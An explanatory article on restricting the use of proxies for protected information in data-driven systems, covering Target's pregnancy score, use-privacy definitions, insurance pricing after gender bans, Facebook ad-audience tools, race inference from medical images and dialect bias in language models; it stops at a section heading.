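# Restricting the use of proxies for protected information in data-driven systems

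## Background: limiting what a system does with information

A data-driven system is software that uses large amounts of data about people to make decisions about them, such as which advertisement to show someone or whether to offer them a loan. Its core is usually a predictor, or model, which is a program that takes facts about a person as inputs and returns a guess or a decision. Most predictors come from machine learning, where an algorithm builds the program from patterns in past records.

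Laws, company policies and social norms put some facts off limits for some decisions. US law, for example, forbids lenders to decide on the basis of race. Such a fact is protected information for that decision, and formulas write it as Z. Keeping Z out of a system's inputs may change little, because other data about the same person can predict it. In a segregated city, a home address predicts race fairly well. A proxy is a variable, or a quantity computed from several variables, that has a strong association with protected information. Association means how well one quantity predicts another across a population, whatever the cause. (Some researchers add further conditions before they call something a proxy.)

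In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) gave the name "use privacy" to norms about what a system does with information, as opposed to what it collects, holds or discloses, and used a shop as their main example.

### A retailer's pregnancy score

The US retailer Target wanted to advertise to women in the second trimester of pregnancy, before other companies used public birth records to send them offers. Duhigg reported in the New York Times article *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012) that two marketers asked Target statistician Andrew Pole in 2002 whether he could work out that a customer was pregnant even if she did not want Target to know.

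Pole needed data on shoppers he already knew were pregnant. Women who joined Target's baby-shower registry had volunteered their due dates, so he could track how their purchases changed as the date approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and more calcium, magnesium and zinc supplements at some point in the first 20 weeks. Many people buy lotion, so one purchase is weak evidence of pregnancy, but by combining about 25 products Pole could give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate her due date. He scored every regular female shopper in Target's national database and got a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant. In this example, pregnancy is the protected information and the score is a proxy for it.

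The project is well attested. Pole described it in a conference talk in October 2010, according to the conference's founder, Eric Siegel, whose account Piatetsky reprinted in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?* (2014). The evidence for the story that made it famous is much weaker. In Duhigg's article, a man walks into a Target outside Minneapolis to complain that the company is sending his daughter, still in high school, coupons for baby clothes and cribs. Days later he apologises, because she is pregnant. Duhigg's source was one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. When Duhigg sent Target a summary of his reporting, the company replied that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information, but would not say which. Siegel also says that the article only implies that the coupons came from Pole's model. Some details have changed in retelling. The AI Incident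 Database's *Incident 170* places the family in Atlanta, which in Duhigg's article is the home of a fictional shopper used to illustrate the score.

Even if the anecdote were true, it would show little about how well the model worked. *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant* (2020), an essay reproduced in the same database, points out that coupons mailed at random would also reach some pregnant teenagers whose fathers did not know. Kaiser Fung, a data analyst who has built similar systems for retailers, told Harford, for *Big Data* (2014), that such systems have a "huge false positive issue". Suppose that 200 of 10,000 shoppers are pregnant, and that a model flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It flags 160 shoppers who are pregnant and 490 who are not, so about three in four flags are wrong. A Target executive told Duhigg that the company put lawn mowers next to nappies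 in its mailings so that pregnant women would not feel spied on. Fung thinks Target mixed its offers because it knew that many of the booklets would go to women who were not pregnant.

These doubts matter less for use privacy than they may seem to. The invented model above is wrong most of the time, but it raises a marketer's hit rate from 2% to about 25%, which is reason enough to act on it. The objection to the practice is that Target chose whom to approach by their likely pregnancy. That objection holds even if the model makes mistakes and the story of the angry father is untrue. As Datta and colleagues stress, it also holds if nobody set out to predict pregnancy. A model that Target had trained only to predict sales of nappies could have come to rely on much the same products.

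### What rules on collection and disclosure leave open

A rule against collecting health information would not have stopped Pole. Target got its customers' shopping histories from their ordinary purchases, which it linked to a customer number whenever someone paid by credit card, used a coupon or opened one of its emails. The women on the registry had willingly given Target their due dates, and it used that information to guess the due dates of women who had not shared theirs. Those other women could have prevented this only by shopping elsewhere.

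Rules on disclosure don't solve the problem either. Target drew the inference on its own computers and wrote to the customer herself, so no outsider learned anything except the father in the anecdote. The company told Duhigg that it complied with all federal and state laws, including those on protected health information. Pole conceded that a company can follow the law and still make people "queasy".

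Under an influential theory of privacy, which Datta and colleagues take from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whether a flow of information is proper depends on the context it comes from. Nobody expects dealings between a shop and its customers to produce health information, so under this theory that flow is improper. The restriction is hard to enforce because the shop receives only purchase data, which is permitted, and computes the health information from it. Retailers also have a great deal of background knowledge, and Datta and colleagues cite a 2006 result by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork that, in general, nobody can keep data about individuals useful and also prevent every inference from it by someone with enough such knowledge.

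Dwork was also among the inventors of differential privacy, the best-known mathematical guarantee in the field. A differentially private computation over many people's records adds enough randomness that every possible result is almost equally probable, within a fixed factor, on any two datasets that differ only in one person's record. Anyone who sees the result therefore learns almost nothing that depends on whether that person took part.

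Suppose Pole had built his score with differential privacy. The formula would have come out nearly the same with or without any particular woman on the registry, so nobody could work back from it to her purchases or due date. But it would still give a high score to unscented lotion bought with zinc, since that pattern holds across thousands of women and does not depend on any one of them. Target could then apply the formula to the purchases of a shopper who never joined the registry. Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about the people whose data went into it, but not which facts about a person a decision relies on. A company may well want to protect both the people in the training data and the people it later scores with the model.

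### Earlier rules on use

Privacy policies had long contained promises about how information would be used. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, sorted these promises into two types. A "not-for" rule bans a purpose, as when Yahoo said its practice was not to use the content of stored emails for marketing. An "only-for" rule lists the permitted purposes and bans the rest, as the US health privacy law HIPAA does when it lets hospitals use records for treatment and billing.

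To enforce either type, an auditor has to know what an action was for. Tschantz and colleagues imagine a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to his own private practice for a special test. He may want a diagnosis or just the fee. They propose that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose, whether or not the plan works. To check this against ordinary usage, they surveyed people about a hospital that promised to share records only for treatment, and got 187 usable responses. When a case worker shared a record to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said he had obeyed the policy. When he shared it only to cut costs and the patient happened to recover, 71% said he had not obeyed it.

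The phrase "simulating ignorance" comes from the sequel. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013), in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, asked how an auditor could tell whether someone had used a particular fact, when the fact sits in a database record that they may open for other reasons. Their example is an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. It has three advertisements, with different payoffs:

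| | Female visitor | Male visitor | Average, if half are female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Ad 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ad 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

A network that looks up gender shows women Ad 1 and men Ad 3, while one that plans as though gender were unknown and impossible to find out shows everyone Ad 2. The auditor works out the best plan under this assumption and compares it with the network's logs. If the network took an action that would be worse than the best one under the same assumption, the auditor has reason to suspect that it used gender. Formally, the method treats any two observations that differ only in the protected fact as the same observation.

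That last step also allows the use of proxies. Suppose the database includes each visitor's browsing history. Two visitors with different histories still count as different observations, so the planner may use the history to estimate gender. Once a history makes a visitor more than two-thirds likely to be female, Ad 1 has a higher expected payoff than Ad 2. The network would then pass the audit by showing Ad 1, and if the auditor's model included the link between browsing and gender, showing Ad 2 to that visitor would look like the violation. The rule restricts only explicit use, meaning use of the protected fact itself, and does not restrict the use of proxies for it.

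The same gap appears in a much larger, working system. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (Sen, Guha and colleagues, 2014) describes how Microsoft checked the code behind its search engine, Bing, against the company's privacy promises. Lawyers and privacy staff write the promises in a simple language called Legalease, made of nested "allow" and "deny" clauses. One clause might deny the use of IP addresses for advertising, with an exception for truncated addresses. A tool called Grok labels columns of data by type, at first by matching patterns in their names, and then tracks the labels as data moves between programs. A violation occurs when data reaches a program whose purpose is forbidden for that data's label.

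Grok, which a team of five set up, handled about 77,000 jobs a day. After developers in only 12 teams had checked some of the labels by hand, accurate labels covered 60% of the data graph. But Sen and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive data can often be inferred from data that is not sensitive, and that Grok cannot detect such an inference unless someone has labelled it. They suggest reducing this risk by grouping data types that can reasonably be inferred from each other. For a pregnancy score, someone would have to group lotion and zinc with health data in advance.

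### Use privacy with proxies included

Datta and colleagues set out to close this gap in 2017. They asked that a system "simulate ignorance" of protected information by using neither the information nor its proxies in its decisions, instead of trying to prevent the inference. A system can comply by never drawing the inference, or by drawing it without letting it affect anything. A retailer that computed Pole's score and then mailed every customer the same booklet would comply. This does not help a customer who objects to Target knowing at all, and the 2017 paper presents use restrictions as a complement to limits on collection and disclosure.

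An outright ban on proxies would forbid too much. Income may be associated with health, yet few people would want a lender to ignore income. The definition therefore combines an automated search with a human judgement. Given a type of protected information and a population, a program is searched for proxy use, which is roughly an intermediate computation inside the program that is both strongly associated with the protected information and influential on the output. Each instance is a witness, a specific piece of the program that someone can examine. A person then makes a normative judgement about whether that use is acceptable. This judge is called an "oracle" because the theory takes the answer as given and does not try to compute it. A program violates use privacy if it contains at least one witness that the judge finds inappropriate.

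In Target's case, the program is whatever selects customers for the baby mailings, and the witness is the score. Because association depends on the population, the same program could violate use privacy among one retailer's customers but not among another's. A witness is not a violation until someone judges that the use is inappropriate. In a large company, Datta and colleagues expect a privacy compliance team with legal, ethical and technical expertise to make that judgment.

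All this assumes that the auditor is either the system's operator or a regulator whom the operator assists, and that the operator gives accurate information and does not try to evade detection. The auditor also needs to be able to read the model's internals (white-box access), along with a representative set of inputs and a list of what counts as protected. Few outsiders have these. When Duhigg flew to Minneapolis to ask Target about its model, a guard told him he was on a list of prohibited visitors. Datta and colleagues propose using an internal auditor or a trusted third party to ease worries about trade secrets.

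The most awkward requirement is data on the protected fact. To measure how well lotion predicts pregnancy, the auditor needs to know which customers in a sample are pregnant, and purchase databases rarely record that. The auditor may first have to infer who is pregnant, which is the inference customers object to. Datta and colleagues defend this by arguing that privacy depends on the purpose of a use as well as on the information. They compare it to affirmative action, which requires someone to record or infer who belongs to a minority. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but customers would have to trust the auditor with information they would not give the shop.

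The definition also applies outside privacy. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, a companion paper by Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), applies it to protected classes such as race and sex, with a bank in place of the retailer and zip codes in place of purchases. In nearly the same wording, it says that a program exhibits proxy discrimination if it contains a proxy use of a protected class that the judge finds inappropriate. However, the judge can accept different reasons for the use. For instance, an employer or lender in the United States can sometimes plead business necessity, which would be an unusual defence for a crib advertisement.

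## Why leaving out a protected attribute does not remove its effect

The simplest way to keep a protected attribute out of a decision is to delete it from the data and train the model on what is left. Researchers call this unawareness. It guarantees that two people whose records differ only in the protected attribute get the same result. But the attribute can still affect decisions through its proxies, and training gives them more weight once the attribute is missing. If someone then deletes the worst proxies, retraining can replace them with others.

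### Other inputs carry the same information

A dataset encodes an attribute redundantly if other columns reveal it. One column may be enough, such as a name on a CV that reveals an applicant's gender. Other cases require a combination of columns. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives browsing history as an example.

A combination of inputs can reveal much more than any one of them, as with the products behind Target's pregnancy score. Suppose half of a population has Z = 1, and two yes-or-no inputs, X and W, each equal 1 for 80% of those people and 20% of everyone else. Someone with X = 1 has an 80% chance of having Z = 1. If W is also 1, and the two inputs are unrelated within each group, the chance is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. US lenders combine inputs this way when they check their own models for bias. They rarely know an applicant's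 race, so they often estimate it from surname and address together, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*.

Ceccon and colleagues measure how much information a dataset contains about a protected attribute by training a separate model to predict the attribute from all the other inputs. They score the model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

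Models can predict a patient's race very well from medical images, even when people see no sign of it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists had widely assumed to be almost impossible. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Models given patients' age, sex, diseases and body size instead of the images reached only about 0.65.

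The result is stronger for some kinds of image than for others. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, November 2026) covers 1.3 million microscope slides of tissue from 257,322 patients. Averaged across organs, the AUC was 0.83 for predicting sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. For race it ranged from 0.53 in the pancreas, barely better than guessing, to 0.79 in skin. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that AI predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart but predicted race much less well, apparently by relying on other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

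Researchers disagree about why X-rays predict a patient's race. Gichoya and colleagues tested body size, disease and several other explanations and found none that accounted for it, whereas *RadDiff* (2026) attributes it largely to non-biological differences in the images. The answer matters to doctors, but even if the cause is how hospitals take X-rays, a system that is not given a patient's race can still infer it from the images.

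Ordinary writing can also reveal a lot about the writer. Researchers were already building programs to guess writers' age and gender in 2013. A decade later, Staab and colleagues tested language models on 520 real Reddit profiles labelled with eight personal attributes. *SPARC* (2026) summarises their finding that the models could infer such attributes without having memorised anything about the writers. The clues can be slight. One test sentence in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reads "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here", and the labelled answer is Tokyo.

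*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) describes the ability of language models to infer personal attributes from text as well established, though it studies how six leading models misjudge the ages of young people who write formally. An attacker may not need the text to infer these attributes. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), the attacker sees only numbers from a language model's internal memory after the model has read someone's comments. For 300 fictional authors, the attacker's guesses at age were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 for always guessing the median age. Guesses at sex, relationship status and education were also more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

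All these results show that a model can infer the attribute when trained or asked to predict it. Chen and colleagues state that this does not demonstrate that a clinical model uses the information.

### Training shifts weight onto correlated inputs

When a missing attribute helps predict the outcome, a model can predict more accurately by using information about that attribute contained in other variables. In an invented example, half of a car insurer's customers are men (Z = 1), and 80% of the men and 20% of the women drive sports cars (X = 1). A customer's expected claims, in hundreds of pounds a year, are 10 + 5Z + 2X, so being a man adds £500 and driving a sports car adds £200 for men and women alike.

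Now the insurer deletes sex from its data and trains a model that uses only the type of car. Men with sports cars are 40% of all customers and women with sports cars are 10%, so 80% of sports-car drivers are men. The average claims for all sports-car drivers are 10 + 5 × 0.8 + 2 = 16. Only 20% of drivers of other cars are men, so the average for that group is 10 + 5 × 0.2 = 11. The model predicts 16 and 11 because those are the most accurate predictions it can make from the car alone. A sports car now appears to add 5, although its own effect is 2.

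Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. With one yes-or-no input, the weight that the model gives X is

own effect of X + effect of Z × [P(Z=1 | X=1) − P(Z=1 | X=0)],

which here is 2 + 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 5. The extra 3 is the effect of sex, which the model now charges to the car. Nobody has to intend this or even notice it.

The table compares the model with 12.5 + 2X, a formula that also ignores sex but keeps the sports car at its own weight of 2. Both bring in the same total premium.

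| | Share of customers | True expected claims | Model trained without sex | Car kept at its own weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, sports car | 40% | 17 | 16 | 14.5 |
| Men, other car | 10% | 15 | 11 | 12.5 |
| Women, sports car | 10% | 12 | 16 | 14.5 |
| Women, other car | 40% | 10 | 11 | 12.5 |
| Average gap, men minus women | | 6.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Deleting sex cuts the gap in average price from 6.2 to 3.0, but 1.8 of the remaining gap comes from the shifted weight. Women with sports cars also pay more than their expected claims (16 against 12) because the model prices them much like men, while men with other cars pay less than theirs (11 against 15).

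The European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that sex must not affect individual premiums from 21 December 2012, so European insurers had to remove it from their pricing formulas. In *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?*, Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2016) used data from a car insurer to compare a formula that omits sex with one in which the other variables do not adjust to its removal, as in the last two columns of the table. They concluded that omitting sex would probably let other variables act as proxies for it among younger and older drivers.

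Stephen McDonald of Newcastle Business School studied what UK insurers actually charged. *Markets get around silly regulations*, an Adam Smith Institute post that welcomes his finding, quotes his abstract. McDonald used a triple-difference design, which compares price changes over time between groups that a ban should affect differently. After the ruling, prices for 21-year-olds fell in relative terms in occupations with more women and rose in those usually done by men. He found no such change for older drivers, and no evidence that insurers used the type of car as a proxy.

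Prices are indirect evidence, because insurers may change several things at once. In California, insurers must file their pricing rules with the state, so the rules can be examined directly. Demirci's preliminary draft, *Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), examines filings from 2015 to 2020, a period that includes the state's January 2019 ban on pricing by gender. Demirci used a national travel survey to identify characteristics that predict gender, then checked whether their weights in the filed rules had changed. Risk scores for car types associated with young men rose by up to 20%. The price gap between young men and young women, about 15% before the ban, fell by 8 percentage points when compared with older drivers and by 4 points when compared with other states. As in the invented example, the gap shrank while the weight on a correlated input grew. McDonald's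 result on cars was different, which suggests that the input that gains weight varies from market to market.

In a statement carried by Actuarial Post under the title *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, the credit rating agency Fitch accepted that British insurers seemed to be putting more weight on occupation since the ban, but argued that occupation is a valid risk factor because it reflects driving habits. According to ITIJ's *Industry adapts to gender rule*, Fitch also pointed to a 2011 survey in which harbour pilots, mostly men, got lower quotes than nurses, mostly women. Both points may be true, but they only establish that occupation has its own effect, like the 2 in the example. They do not explain why its weight would go up when sex was removed from the formula. The survey was also taken before the ban, so it cannot show what happened afterwards.

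Current prices also cannot show whether insurers use proxies for sex. Which? reported in *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* that quotes in the first quarter of 2025 averaged £1,695 for drivers who chose the title "Mr" and £720 for those who chose "Ms". Comparison sites told the magazine that insurers do not use the title and that men present more risk on average, for instance through serious driving convictions. A price gap alone does not show proxy use, since in the example a gap of 1.2 remains even when the car has only its own weight. HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019) similarly found that final prices could not show whether the ban on using sex had worked, because insurers had meanwhile found new ways to measure risk, such as devices that record how people drive. Its interviews did suggest that insurers were very unlikely to be using sex directly.

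The same shift can happen with an attribute that insurers never used. Standard pricing models leave out ethnicity but include postcode, which predicts it. A study of a motor insurance portfolio, described by City, University of London in *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023), found that such models would charge young members of one minority ethnic group more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect. The study's proposed remedy is to average ethnicity out of the predictions. *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, from the UK regulator, the FCA, found large differences in premiums between areas with different shares of minority residents, but much smaller ones after adjusting for expected claims. The two findings are compatible, because adjusting for expected claims will hide the shift if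 the estimate of those claims comes from a model with a shifted weight.

### Deleting one proxy brings in another

A regulator might respond by banning the sports car from the formula as well. Suppose the insurer also records W, whether a customer subscribes to a certain magazine. Subscribing has no effect on claims, but 80% of men and 20% of women subscribe. A model trained on both the car (X) and W gives the subscription a weight of about 2.2, because subscribers are more likely to be male. If the insurer deletes the car and retrains, that weight rises to about 3.7. The average price gap between men and women falls from 3.8 to 2.2, but the model loses the car's information about claims, and the price now depends on a subscription that doesn't affect them.

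When a source of data is rich, it may be impractical to remove every proxy. Gichoya and colleagues divided chest X-rays into nine squares and found that neural networks could still predict race when any one square was removed. In most cases, a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Networks trained on images filtered until no anatomy was recognisable also predicted race well.

Facebook had the same problem with a commercial system. Its Lookalike Audiences tool found users who resembled a list of people supplied by an advertiser, such as existing customers. After the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued over housing discrimination, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to build a restricted version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job advertisements. The new tool could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views or whom a user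 was "interested in". It also could not use school or zip code, which are obvious proxies for protected attributes. The tool could still use region, profession and field of study, and Facebook said that it looked for similarities in online behaviour.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested both tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019). They drew lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, varying the proportion of men, and had each tool build an audience from every list. They then showed all the audiences the same advertisement for a search engine and used Facebook's statistics to measure who saw it. When the list contained only women, the old tool's audience was 96.1% women and the restricted tool's was 91.2%. When the list contained only men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% men, respectively. Age followed the same pattern, with lists of people aged 18 to 24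 producing audiences with an average age of about 22 under either tool.

Facebook does not report race, so Sapiezynski and colleagues estimated it indirectly. They built audiences from lists of Black or white voters in North Carolina, then measured how far each audience's estimated reach fell when they excluded a separate list of 900,000 voters of known race. The figures show how much of each large list the audiences contained:

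| Source list | Tool | Share of Black voters' list | Share of white voters' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The restricted tool was no less skewed than the old one in these samples, but it was slightly less skewed across 20 repetitions with each group. Most members of the audiences were not in the voter records, so Sapiezynski and colleagues call the racial result suggestive rather than conclusive.

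The researchers also posed as an employer looking for people like its current staff. They uploaded every possible Facebook staff email address of two to five letters, which matched about 11,000 users, and advertised jobs to the resulting Special Ad audience. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the advertisement, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers.

If everyone on a list is a woman, gender is an excellent predictor of who belongs on it, and a system without access to gender will do best by using behaviour that differs between women and men. Sapiezynski and colleagues could not tell from outside which behaviour Facebook's tool used, and they do not accuse the company of breaking the settlement or building the tool badly.

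### When encoded information changes the output

One reply is that encoding an attribute in the inputs or a model's internal features is harmless as long as the model does not use it. The formula for omitted-variable bias partly supports this. If Z has no effect on the outcome, omitting it adds no weight to X, however well X predicts Z. A network could encode enough information from an X-ray to infer a patient's race without using that information to detect fluid around the lungs.

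Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why a model may not use race to detect disease even when its features can predict race. The model's last layer computes each prediction by weighting features from earlier layers. Researchers often freeze those features, train a new last layer to predict race, and treat success as a warning sign. But the new layer has its own weights, so the two tasks can use different combinations of the same features, and the race prediction may then be of no use for detecting disease.

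In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 230,697 X-rays. They took the features that general-purpose image models produced and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a given attribute. They then retrained a simple classifier for each medical finding and recorded how far its AUC dropped.

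| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average drop in AUC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

How well the features encoded an attribute was a poor predictor of how much the findings depended on it. The strength of the association between the attribute and the finding was a much better predictor, as expected from the formula.

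This is good evidence that a model can encode an attribute without using it, but it doesn't prove that these models ignored sex and race. The subtraction removed only linear traces, and a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91 from what was left. A non-linear method of removal again put sex and race at the bottom of the five attributes that Kim and colleagues tried. But if the first classifier relied on race and the retrained one found a substitute, as the insurer's model did when the car was removed from its data, accuracy would hardly change. A small drop therefore shows that the classifier could do without the attribute, not that it hadn't been using it.

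*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models for X-rays, eye images and skin images all encode age, race and sex, and that this leads to unequal performance between groups. Kim and colleagues also found unequal performance by race, but the gaps were at least 30 times larger than the drop in performance from removing race. They attribute the gaps instead to differences in how common each finding is in each group. Unequal performance therefore does not prove that a model uses a proxy either.

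A model learns the effect of Z from its training records, which may be wrong. Ceccon and colleagues changed some favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones for members of a disadvantaged group before training. They found that such errors, combined with proxies, could contribute far more to discrimination than a shortage of data about the group, which is usually blamed. Biased records can make an attribute predictive when it would not otherwise be, and a model trained without that attribute then relies on its proxies instead.

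The reply does not apply to the Facebook and insurance studies because their evidence comes from outputs or pricing rules. Sapiezynski and colleagues changed the gender balance of a list and found that the audience changed with it. Demirci directly observed changes in the pricing weights.

The best evidence that language models act on proxies comes from dialect. African American English is a variety of English with its own consistent rules, and many of its speakers are Black, so text written in it is a cue to the author's race. Linguists have long used a "matched guise" test, in which listeners judge speakers' character from recordings in different dialects or languages. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) recounts how Hofmann and colleagues adapted this test in 2024. They gave language models pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in African American English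 and one in Standard American English, and measured the probability the models assigned to various adjectives describing the author. Negative stereotypes were more probable for African American English. When the prompt stated the author's race, the same models were much more favourable. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) adds that this contrast was especially marked in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. That training seems to have improved what models say about a race when the prompt names it, but to have done little to change how they respond to dialect.

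Later results are broader and closer to real decisions. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their authors as less educated and less hireable, though the difference in hireability was statistically significant for only 14. According to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), the bias grows when a model directly compares versions of a text in different dialects, as an employer ranking applicants might ask it to. These tests change the dialect but keep the meaning the same, so the dialect must cause the difference in ratings.

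It is less clear that the models are responding to race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) uses only prompts in African American English and tries to separate the effect of the language's form, measured by a standard readability score, from the effect of the race that the model infers. The readability score had a significant effect in eight of nine combinations of model and task. Inferred race had a significant effect in three of the six combinations where its effect could be estimated. One model, OLMo-2, answered "White" or "Unknown" for nearly every prompt, so its reaction to dialect can hardly have depended on recognising Black authors. Deleting any mention of race from the prompt would not prevent either effect.

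## How strongly must a variable predict protected information to be a proxy?

Most facts about people predict their race, sex or health at least slightly. If any association made a variable a proxy, nearly every input to every model would be one. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares the definitions in use and treats the ability to predict a protected fact as a matter of degree, so a restriction on proxies has to set a cut-off. Researchers disagree about the cut-off and about what to measure. Some measure how closely a variable matches the protected information across a whole population, and others check whether any single value of the variable reveals it.

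### Prediction in both directions

Datta and colleagues start with the perfect proxy. A variable X is a perfect proxy for Z if each determines the other, meaning that there are functions f and g for which

Pr(Z = f(X)) = Pr(X = g(Z)) = 1.

X and Z don't have to use the same labels. A variable that is 0 for every pregnant customer and 1 for everyone else carries the same information as a record of pregnancy, and a program can use it just as well.

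The reason for also requiring Z to determine X is less obvious, since an advertiser only needs to infer pregnancy from purchases. Datta and colleagues want the definition to pick out the part of an input that matches the protected fact. If the last digit of a zip code predicts race and the other digits do not, the last digit is the proxy, and a program that reads only the other digits does not use a proxy. They also worry that a definition requiring only one-way prediction would rule out most machine-learned models, because a large set of inputs can usually predict a protected fact.

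In a simplified version of the main example, half of a shop's customers are pregnant and each customer buys one of four equally common products. Pregnant customers buy vitamins or lotion, and everyone else buys wine or camping gear. A program that advertises to buyers of vitamins and lotion reaches exactly the pregnant customers. A second program advertises to buyers of vitamins and camping gear. Half of those buyers are pregnant, the same share as among all customers, so the program's choices are statistically independent of pregnancy. But both programs use the purchase, which reveals pregnancy with certainty, so under a one-way definition the purchase would count as a proxy even in the harmless second program. Under the two-way definition it does not, because knowing that a customer is pregnant does not reveal whether she bought vitamins or lotion.

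Tschantz points out that the two-way definition can seem counterintuitive. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a locker number reveals the user's sex, but it is not a proxy under this definition because knowing someone's sex does not reveal their locker number. Datta and colleagues replied that the number can yield a proxy when a program uses it to work out which locker room someone was in.

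### A graded measure

Perfect proxies are rare, so Datta and colleagues also define a score from 0 to 1. It is built from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the value x and the sum covers every value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely values has 2 bits, and a fact that everyone already knows has none. H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The strength of X as a proxy for Z is

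d(X,Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z).

If each variable determines the other, no uncertainty remains and d is 1. If they are unrelated, learning one does nothing to narrow down the other, and d is 0. Relabelling the values leaves the probabilities alone, so it leaves d alone too. Statisticians call this measure normalised mutual information, because it equals the information that X and Z share (their mutual information) divided by H(X,Z). X is an "ε-proxy" if d is at least ε, a threshold that the auditor chooses. (Later work on linear models uses squared correlation instead.)

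Suppose X and Z are yes-or-no variables, each evenly split, that agree for 80% of people. Someone who knows Z still has −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits of uncertainty about X, and the same is true in reverse. The total uncertainty about the pair is 1 + 0.72 = 1.72 bits, so d = 1 − 1.44/1.72 = 0.16. That may look low, given how often the variables agree. They would have to agree for about 94% of people for d to reach 0.5.

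The table adds the purchase variable from the shop, a test for one of the shop's products, and the locker number in a gym with 200 equally popular lockers, 100 for each sex. Z is evenly split in every case.

| X | Bits left about X, knowing Z | Bits left about Z, knowing X | Bits in the pair | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no variable, agrees with Z 80% of the time | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.72 | 0.16 |
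| Which of four products a customer bought | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Whether a customer bought vitamins | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| Which of 200 lockers someone used | 6.64 | 0 | 7.64 | 0.13 |

The purchase variable scores 0.5, although it comes from the example meant to show how two-way prediction avoids flagging a harmless program. In an experiment on census data, Datta and colleagues describe a proxy use with ε = 0.1 as relatively strong. At that threshold, both the purchase and the simple check for vitamins, which the harmless program has to make, are proxies. A two-way measure therefore avoids flagging one-way predictors if the auditor requires a perfect match, but not at a threshold like the one Datta and colleagues use in practice.

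In general, a variable with k equally common values that fully reveals an evenly split Z scores 1/log₂ k, so it needs more than 1,024 values to score below 0.1. The measure gives a predictor a lower score for containing irrelevant detail, which can produce odd rankings. The locker number always predicts sex correctly, yet it scores lower than a variable that is wrong a fifth of the time. Datta and colleagues' reply to Tschantz helps here, because a program that checks whether the locker number is above 100 contains a computation that scores 1, and a search through the program would find it. The reply doesn't help with the harmless advertising program, which a person would still have to clear.

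### When one revealing value is enough

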